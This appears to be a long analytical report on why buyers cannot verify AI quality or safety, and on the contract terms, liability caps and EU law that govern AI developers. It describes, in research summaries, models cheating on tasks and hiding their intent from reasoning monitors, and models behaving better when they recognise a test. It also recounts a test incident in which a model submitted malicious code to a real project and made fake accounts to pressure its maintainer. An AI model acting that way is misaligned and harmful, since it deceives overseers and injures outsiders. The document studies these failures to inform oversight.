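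The evidence on whether honesty carries over from one task to another is mixed. Vaid cites earlier research in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks during training went on to cheat on unrelated ones, so training a model not to cheat on code might make it more honest elsewhere. In Vaid's own experiments, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had not. But the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. An agent's behaviour depended so much on what it had just seen that good conduct in one setting is a poor guide to its conduct in another.

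Pressure from buyers might also remove only the cheating they can detect. Vaid describes work in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. A programmer can still catch such a model with a hidden test. A company that buys a contract summary has no equivalent test. Competition over code may get the company a more capable model, but it gives the company little reason to believe that the model or its seller took care over the summary.

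## Why a buyer cannot check that a model is safe

A company that gives an AI agent access to its servers wants to know whether the agent did the job and whether it would do something destructive in a situation that hasn't come up yet. The company can often check that the job was done by running the code the agent wrote. But that test reveals little about whether the agent would do something destructive later, because an unsafe model, like a safe one, will behave well nearly all the time.

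Suppose an unsafe model does serious damage once in a million tasks, a safe one never does, and a buyer at first thinks the model is equally likely to be either. After 10,000 tasks without serious damage, the buyer's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe should fall only from 50% to 49.75%. The developer could learn much more from all its users together. If 800 million users each gave the unsafe model one task a week, it would do serious damage about 800 times a week, though somebody would still have to notice these failures.

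A buyer can't make a developer test for safety by paying only for good results. Until the model causes damage, the buyer has no bad result to show, so a developer that skipped its safety testing gets paid just like one that did it.

### How many clean trials it takes

If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. It drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. With 300 such trials, a tester can rule out failure rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million trials if the model never fails, and about 4.7 million if it fails once. Three million trials would cost $30,000 at one cent each, but $30 million if each is a long agent task that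 costs $10.

The formula also assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the situations the model will meet in use. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios three times each and sees no failures. The upper bound is 1% if chance decides each run, but 3% if the scenario decides whether the model misbehaves, because the repeats then add no information and only 100 trials count. Failures in use can also come in clusters. The agents in Vaid's experiments seldom cheated alone but usually did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so even thousands of clean trials with single agents would have been poor evidence about a team.

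Testing also depends on someone noticing the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehaviour after it released GPT-5.4 and found none. By the 3/*n* rule, this would rule out any kind more common than one in 233,000 replies. But the researchers assumed their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds, so they could rule out only rates above roughly one in 35,000.

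### Models that recognise a test

Clean trials are weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better when it is. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

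Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast with GPT-5.2. When they asked it directly, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of ordinary test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It mentioned being tested much less often while doing the tasks. In 1.2% of one group of tests for misbehaviour and 26.8% of another, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

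At worst, a model would behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised 99% of tests, only 30,000 of three million trials without a failure would count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognised all of them, no number of trials would help.

It is unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. It also cites evidence that what models learn about tests during training may make them act more safely without mentioning a test, which a tester who reads the model's reasoning would miss.

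### The UK replay of a real attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

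Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model from submitting the malicious code. When an agent's task grows too long for its memory, the system replaces the history with a written summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the submission and inserted up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating everything it interacted with.

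The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. They did change its answers when the researchers questioned it. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Only an added section telling it not to attack made a large difference, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

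Any buyer can easily ask a model whether an action would be harmful, but here a correct answer did not predict safe behaviour. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. For three of the five, this mismatch between answer and behaviour mostly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked.

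Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified supported continuing the task. The researchers suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its work, although they had no access to its details. Such reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

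The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
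| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5's record of zero attacks is more reassuring to a buyer than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable route, so it might attack an easier target, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking was wrong. But Opus 5.5 was tested on 100 scenarios, three times each, so even taken at face value, its record rules out only attack rates above 1% to 3%.

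The newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. The exercise may instead overstate how readily GPT-6 Astra would attack a real network, because in 89% of runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

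### What interpretability and outside evaluators can establish

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, which may show that it has recognised a test even if its output doesn't mention one. Anthropic uses these methods in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a buyer can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

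Researchers can sometimes stop a model's recognition of a test from affecting its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A buyer would want this measurement, but Hua and colleagues had built the difference into the model themselves and knew what to look for. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which Li and colleagues note outsiders don't have for closed models.

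Outside evaluators get more access than customers do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's researchers could read four models' full reasoning and run them with their safeguards off. They found no confirmed sabotage, but that finding covers only the situations they tried. UK AISI describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent", because they must establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is harder than establishing what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

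Developers can also search their own records. Anthropic first found three break-ins by its models during tests, and later a fourth, in a set of transcripts that its first scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These totals don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the trials in which the model had both the opportunity and some reason to attack. A model needs internet access to break into an outside system, and the first stage of the scan found signs of such access in only 9.2 million transcripts. Customers could not repeat the scan, because they don't have the transcripts.

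### How much partial tests still tell a buyer

Imperfect tests are still useful, especially when they find a problem. A company choosing an agent for unsupervised security work learns a lot from the difference between 60% for Mythos 5 and 1% for Opus 5, even if neither figure exactly matches what the company would see in practice. Clean results are evidence against common failures. After 300 clean, realistic trials, the odds that a model fails once in 100 tasks, rather than never, are about 20 times lower than before, but the odds that it fails once in a million tasks are only 0.03% lower.

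Tests can forecast everyday misbehaviour fairly well if they use real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Because the conversations were real, the model classified them as tests about as rarely as it did ordinary traffic. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare it with OpenAI's older tests, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

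The method's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

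Outsiders can use the same method with public data, but less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. An independent group could use this method to give buyers a rough comparison of chatbots, though nobody has shown that it works for agents.

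Testers can also learn about failures too rare to appear in their sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose regularly as the number of questions grew, so they could extend the trend from 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000. Of their forecasts of misuse, 86% were within a factor of ten. This method uses more information from each trial than the 3/*n* rule, which counts a near miss as a clean result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise used 30% of a set of harmful requests to predict the worst results on the remaining 70%.

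Both methods assume that the questions a model gets in use come from the same pool as the test questions. That is reasonable for a chatbot that will face more of the same requests, but much less so for an agent with new tools or a model that recognises tests. Even for chatbots, a good forecast may not last. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept changing its instructions to the models. OpenAI can see such a change in its own traffic, but a customer sees only their own conversations, nearly all of which will look fine.

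## Disclaimers, liability caps and warranties in AI contracts

Making developers pay for bad results would give some protection to buyers who can't check a model in advance. Liability worked well in the laboratory because the software made undertreatment impossible. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead start with a contract written by the developer, which disclaims most of the obligations that the theory requires a seller to have.

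### What the developers promise

Individuals accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) or Google's general terms (2026), which also cover services such as Search and Maps. The table gives the American terms for individuals. Companies that build on the models sign separate agreements, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The table uses OpenAI's business agreement from May 2025. A version from January 2026 keeps the same exceptions to the cap, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

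| | OpenAI, individuals | Anthropic, individuals | Google, general | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | Service matches its documentation | None ("as is") |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
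| Stated exceptions to the cap | None | None | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data | All losses, even direct ones | Indirect losses, lost profits | Indirect losses, lost profits | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data |
| What the customer must do | Evaluate output before using it | Confirm accuracy independently | Not rely on it for professional advice | Evaluate output | Evaluate output and warn its own users |
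| Claims the developer covers | None | None | None | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those arising from its use, if a business | Those arising from any use | Those over unlawful use or breach, if a business | Those over misuse, its content and its applications | Those over misuse and its inputs |

These clauses reduce liability in three steps. Because the developer promises nothing about quality, a wrong answer usually isn't a breach of contract. If a court found a breach anyway, the contract would still exclude liability for many of the losses a wrong answer can cause, such as a lost sale. The cap limits liability for the remaining losses. Anthropic's terms for individuals go furthest by excluding even direct losses, so their cap matters only where the law doesn't allow that exclusion.

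The duty to check output is poorly suited to credence goods. A lawyer can check a contract summary against the contract, but a customer who used a chatbot because they had no lawyer has agreed to a check they can't perform. Programmers are better able to meet the same duty. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) told them to use discretion before relying on generated content, including code.

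The only promise about quality in OpenAI's business agreement covers the input more than the result. If the documentation states that requests for a certain model go to that model, secretly using another model would break the promise, but a wrong answer from the right model probably would not. The customer would also have to prove the substitution. Token counts are even harder to dispute, because the customer accepts fees "based on the usage calculated by OpenAI" and must contest an invoice within 30 days of its date.

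### Who pays when an agent loses money

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for supervising agents and for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Anthropic likewise holds individuals responsible for all actions Claude takes for them.

Banks are also refusing to cover these losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses. The bank has a fair reason to refuse, because it doesn't choose the customer's agent and can't supervise it. But a customer whose agent sends money to the wrong account may get nothing from the bank and, under the standard terms, little or nothing from the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help, because it covers injuries but not lost money.

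A company can be liable for what its chatbot promises customers. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the passenger won. If a company in Air Canada's position had built its chatbot on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model, it would have to absorb most such losses itself, because it must honour the chatbot's promises and has been promised almost nothing by its supplier.

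### What a cap does to the incentive to undertreat

In the baseline example, the garage saves 4 by undertreating a car. If its contract capped damages at 3, the garage would gain 1 from each undertreated car even if every owner proved the failure and collected the full 3. If owners can prove only a share *q* of failures, the cap must be at least 4/*q* to remove the gain, or 40 if they can prove a tenth. An owner loses only 10 when the car doesn't run, so in that case damages equal to the loss would be too low even without a cap.

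The developers' caps are less severe than this for a single small failure, because they are based on a year or half a year of payments. A customer who buys 12 repairs a year at 4 each pays 48, far more than the 10 lost through one bad repair. The disclaimer hurts this customer more than the cap does. But the caps for individuals at OpenAI and Anthropic apply to a customer's total claims, so once those claims reach the cap, the developer pays nothing for further failures.

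Caps matter most when one mistake can cost far more than the subscription. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year would face a cap of $240 at OpenAI or Google and $120 at Anthropic. Suppose an extra safety check would cost the developer $1 a year per subscriber and remove a one-in-10,000 chance of a $50,000 loss. The check is worth $5 to each subscriber, but with a $240 cap it saves the developer at most 2.4 cents in damages, so a developer that cared only about damages would skip it.

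Customers might not pursue even the small claims a cap allows. OpenAI requires individuals to arbitrate most disputes unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and it bars class actions. If a fault cost a million subscribers $50 each, the total loss would be $50 million. If only 1% of them claimed, OpenAI would pay at most $500,000.

### When courts set such terms aside

The developers' limits on liability apply only as far as the law allows. California law governs OpenAI's and Google's American terms for individuals. A court there can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which generally means one that surprised the weaker party or left them no real choice, and that is also unreasonably one-sided. Standard AI terms partly meet the first test because individuals can't negotiate them. The second is harder to meet, because a judge may think it reasonable for a company charging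 $20 a month, or nothing, to refuse liability for its users' business losses.

California courts generally won't let a company excuse itself in advance from liability for fraud, wilful injury or gross negligence. This rule protects customers better against overcharging than against undertreatment. A developer that billed for a large model and secretly ran a small one would be lying about what it sold, so its liability cap probably wouldn't protect it. A developer that spent too little on safety testing but never promised any wouldn't have lied, so its customers would need to show something like gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care.

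American law on the sale of goods also protects a buyer whose contract allows only one remedy, such as repair. If that remedy fails in its essential purpose, the buyer can usually turn to others. It is unclear how far this law applies to AI services, and OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their business terms that their liability limits apply even if a remedy fails in this way.

European consumers get more protection. Under EU law, a term that a consumer could not negotiate isn't binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. In the UK, a business can't exclude its duty to consumers to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. In its *Europe Terms of Use* for the same ChatGPT service, OpenAI accordingly promises "reasonable skill and care", sets no cap on consumers' claims and lets them sue in their local courts. It also accepts responsibility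 for losses that were reasonably foreseeable or that it caused by breaking the contract. The cap still applies to people in Europe who use the service for business.

European consumers still have to evaluate the output, and a consumer who relied on a wrong answer could expect OpenAI to point out that they hadn't checked it. Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and still found new concerns about responsibility and liability.

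Google's terms also differ between countries. Google uses the phrase "reasonable skill and care" in its version for Vietnam and "as is" in its American one. ConductAtlas (2026) wrongly presents this difference as a change that Google made in June 2026. In the Vietnamese version, Google caps only business users' claims, at $500 or 125% of a year's fees, whichever is more.

Anthropic tells individuals that it would not offer its services without its limits on liability. OpenAI's European terms don't cap its liability to consumers, which is some evidence that a developer can operate without such a cap. But OpenAI may accept uncapped claims in Europe because it expects few of them, so its terms don't show what would happen if many consumers sued.

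### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has ruled that users' ability to check an answer does not excuse the company that supplied it. LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May by a regional court in Munich, concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google adds to its search results. In January, searches for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced summaries that linked the publisher and its subsidiary to subscription traps and other shady practices. The court found that Google's system had confused them with other companies.

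Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information, so it had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The publishers had complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the publishers to an online form. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still brought up a similar summary. Two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

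The court held Google directly liable and banned it from repeating most of the statements, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries were Google's own wording, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them like search results would have left victims without a remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the facts. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

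The ruling did not set aside any contract term. The publishers sued in tort rather than under a contract, so a promise by Google's users to check the facts could not bind the publishers. The court ordered Google to stop but did not order it to pay damages, so the ruling does not show how much a company might owe for past mistakes. A customer who has agreed to check the output is in a weaker position than the publishers, who had made no agreement. Still, other judges may find an instruction to check the output a weak defense when a company presents an answer as finished.

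The ruling may not last. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grunecker, compares the judgment with another recent German decision and describes a debate that is only beginning.

### Why a developer might offer a warranty anyway

A developer can promise more than the law requires, and in theory a good one should. Sanford Grossman explained why in a 1981 paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Suppose three garages offer a repair worth 10 if it works. Their repairs fail 5%, 20% and 50% of the time, and buyers can't tell the garages apart. Without warranties, buyers will pay at most 7.5, the average value of a repair.

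The best garage can instead promise to pay 10 whenever its repair fails. Its customers get 10 whether or not the repair works, so they will pay up to 10, and the garage keeps 9.5 on average after claims. Buyers then know that a garage without a warranty is one of the other two, so they will pay it only 6.5. The middle garage therefore offers a warranty as well and keeps 8. The worst garage earns 5 with or without one. Buyers can learn about a seller's quality from a warranty because it costs a bad seller more than a good one. A seller that offers a warranty also chooses to be liable, and a garage that owes 10 for every failure has no reason to save 4 by undertreating.

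By this logic, buyers should think the worst of a developer that sells "as is", but they have little to compare it with when its main rivals do the same, and Birhane notes that consumers don't understand terms of use well. Developers also have good reasons not to guarantee answers. Many customers couldn't prove a failure, and others cause failures by leaving out facts the model needed. One flaw in a model can also affect every customer at once, so the claims would arrive together.

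Developers offer business customers something close to a warranty against copyright claims. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend customers who are sued for intellectual property infringement over the model's output, and to pay the damages without a cap. Anthropic's promise also covers claims about its training data. Grossman's theory fits copyright unusually well, because a court decides whether infringement occurred, and the developer knows what it trained on while the customer doesn't.

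Some exclusions deal with careless customers. OpenAI doesn't pay if the customer ignored its filters or should have known that the output was infringing. It also doesn't pay if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. Businesses routinely do this with AI-written code, so the promise covers less than it appears to.

Guarantees of performance are much rarer. None of the standard terms in the table guarantees any level of accuracy. The nearest equivalent is payment by result, such as Intercom's charge for each conversation its agent resolves. As with a money-back guarantee, the customer pays nothing for a failure that Intercom recognises, but gets no compensation for any harm the failure causes. A few insurers now cover some losses from AI errors.

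### Would broad liability stop useful software?

Courts or legislatures could impose the liability that developers won't accept by contract. In the twentieth century, courts threw out disclaimers for physical products without any vote by legislators, and they could do the same for AI. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns that imposing such liability on software in general would end the industry's dynamism. It argues that American software has grown up behind a "liability wall", because most tort law concerns physical harm and reasonable care in programming is hard to define. It lists vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers among other innovations that had some protection from lawsuits. These examples prove little on their own, since cars and medicines also developed rapidly while their makers were liable for defects.

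A better argument is that developers collect only a small part of the value their answers create. Suppose 1,000 people each get an answer worth $5, but one of them loses $2,000 because their answer is wrong. The answers do about $3,000 more good than harm. A developer that earns 5 cents per answer takes in only $50, so full liability would lead it to refuse such questions. It could instead raise its price to a little over $2, which most of these users would still pay. But people who can check answers themselves would then pay for insurance they don't need, and a free service would have to find the money elsewhere.

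Schneier argues, on the other side, that a company liable for its human writers' and doctors' mistakes but not for its AI's has a reason to replace people with AI even where the AI does worse work. He accepts that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews, but would welcome the pressure to make them more accurate. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on tests that found mistakes about 10% of the time. That figure assumes that every Google search produces a summary, so it is probably too high.

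Hyperdimensional proposes improving the contracts instead. AI systems would negotiate terms for each business customer, with more generous cover for a florist than for a hospital, and participating developers would get protection from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. Without them, developers would seem to have little reason to offer much more than they do in today's contracts. One reader objects in a comment that contracts don't settle what a negligent developer owes to someone who never signed one.

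Both sides mostly have full compensation in mind, but a smaller payment can be enough to deter undertreatment. A garage that must pay 4 for each undertreated car gains nothing by cheating, although the owner has lost 10. The developer that skipped the $1 safety check would save $10,000 for every $50,000 loss that the check would have prevented, so a penalty of $10,000 per loss would be just enough to make the check worthwhile. That is a fifth of the loss, but about 40 times the $240 cap. The $10,000 penalty would be enough only if subscribers could prove every such loss. If they could prove only one in ten, the penalty would have to be $100,000, twice the loss.

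## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

A developer that cares only about profit will weight damages by the chance of having to pay them. If *D* is the damages for a failure and *q* is the chance of paying them, the developer's effective liability is *qD*. In the baseline example, a garage saves 4 by undertreating a car, so *qD* must be at least 4 to deter it. If damages equal the owner's loss of 10, *q* must be at least 0.4.

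Even a *q* of 0.4 is hard to reach, because someone must notice the failure, trace it to the seller, prove it and collect the money. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, *q* is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is just enough. If each succeeds half the time, *q* is about 0.06 and damages would have to be 64.

Some failures also happen despite honest care. Dulleck and Kerschbamer raise this problem for medicine, where a patient may stay ill after the right treatment. Suppose the expensive repair fails a fifth of the time, and courts can't tell such a failure from undertreatment. A garage with an effective liability of 4 then expects to pay 0.8 in damages even when it is honest. Undertreating adds 3.2 to its expected damages and saves 4, so undertreating is still profitable. Effective liability would have to reach 5 to remove that profit.

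The figure of 4 also holds only if the garage knows what each car needs. If the garage can only estimate a chance *x* that a fault is major, the cheap repair saves it 4 but exposes it to an expected liability of *x* × *qD*. Since the owner loses 10 when a cheap repair fails, the expensive repair is worth doing whenever *x* is above 0.4. A garage with an effective liability of 4 would do it only if it were certain the fault was major. For the garage to choose the expensive repair whenever *x* is above 0.4, effective liability has to equal the owner's whole loss of 10. AI developers are nearly always this uncertain when they decide how much testing or reasoning is enough.

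### Raising damages when proof is unlikely

The textbook remedy is to divide the loss by *q*. If victims collect for one failure in ten, the garage should owe 100 for each proven loss of 10, which brings its average liability per failure back to 10. American courts can raise awards toward this level by adding punitive damages to compensation.

The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An award of 100 for a loss of 10 includes 90 in punitive damages, which is nine times the compensation and so just below that ratio. If victims collected for only one failure in 100, the multiple would be 99. Punitive damages also require more than a mistake. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says they depend on whether the company knew of the danger and released the product anyway.

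A court would also have to know *q*, but nobody has counted the failures that were never discovered. *q* varies by type of failure, too. If damages are 100, the effective liability is 50 for a failure that victims can prove half the time and 1 for a failure they can prove once in 100 times. A developer would spend too much on preventing the first and almost nothing on the second. Large awards also magnify the courts' mistakes, since a careful developer that wrongly loses a case pays ten times the ordinary damages. An essay in Noema recommends punitive damages for another reason, to deal with harms so large that compensation would bankrupt the company.

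### Why AI failures are hard to prove

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next. If a model answers a question dangerously in 1% of runs, an expert witness who repeats the question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing a dangerous answer. The developer may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of a trial.

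A saved copy of the answer shows what the AI system said, but the victim may still have to show that better care would have prevented the harm. Suppose a cheap model gives harmful advice to 3% of users and an expensive one to 2%. If a million people use the cheap model, 30,000 get harmful advice, 10,000 more than with the expensive one. For any one of the 30,000, the chance that using the cheap model caused the harm is therefore one in three. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all 30,000 could lose. With statistics alone, a victim can meet that standard only if undertreatment more than doubles the failure rate. A developer that cuts quality slightly for a huge number of users could therefore do a great deal of harm without paying damages.

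The developer often has the best evidence. Chat logs show what a model wrote, but a victim may not have them, particularly if somebody else was the user. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman suing OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT needed a judge's order to get his logs. Even complete logs don't show which safety tests the developer ran or chose to skip.

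An AI product often involves several companies. A clinic may buy software from a firm that built it on another company's model, and a doctor may act on its output. If the patient is harmed, the model's developer can blame the software firm's instructions, the software firm can blame the model, and both can say that the doctor should have checked. When people use a chatbot directly, the developer can argue that the users chose to follow its advice.

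### What the EU's Product Liability Directive changes

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985, and member countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Victims must prove a defect, their damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes software a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, name AI systems and include software that people use over the internet, so ChatGPT is a product even though nobody takes delivery of it. But the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer might argue that bad advice from a chatbot is only information, and courts will have to decide whether that is right.

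A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Warnings can't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A contract can't limit this liability, so the liability caps in developers' terms don't apply.

The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner didn't use professionally. Only people can claim, not companies, and financial loss alone is not enough. A company whose contract summary missed a clause therefore gets nothing under the directive, however good its proof, so *D* is zero for that kind of undertreatment.

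For the harms it does cover, the directive makes proof easier in several ways:

| Obstacle | Help for the victim | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The system is too complex to explain | Where proof is excessively difficult, showing that a defect or its causal role is likely is enough | The directive doesn't define "likely" |
| The developer holds the evidence | After a plausible claim, a court can order disclosure, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses | A developer can't disclose the results of tests it never ran |
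| The system kept no logs | The court presumes a defect if the law required logs | There is no such presumption if the law didn't |
| Several companies are liable | The victim can claim the whole loss from any of them | The victim still needs a defect in the product or one of its components |
| Someone else also contributed | A third party's act doesn't reduce the company's liability | The victim's own fault can reduce it or remove it |

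Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Once a victim establishes a defect, courts presume that it caused any harm typical of such a defect. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals list machine learning as one reason proof might be excessively difficult. A victim doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from the presumptions.

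These rules help most when something has plainly gone wrong. They do less for the 30,000 users of the cheap model, who would first have to show a defect and then persuade a court to accept a one-in-three chance as "likely". Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so choosing a weaker model would not be enough. The rules also do nothing about harm that nobody notices. Suppose victims notice half of all failures, trace 90% of those to the developer, prove 20% of those, and always collect. Then *q* is 0.09. If the presumptions raised the rate of successful proof to 70%, *q* would rise to about 0.32. This is a large improvement, but with damages of 10 the effective liability would be 3.2, still below 4.

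A company can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter for AI, since tests for dangerous behaviour are immature. But it depends on what science could have found rather than what the company knew, so a developer can't use it to excuse skipping a known test. EU countries may remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

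The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update counts as a new product. AI models that change often should therefore come under the new rules fairly soon. Victims must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

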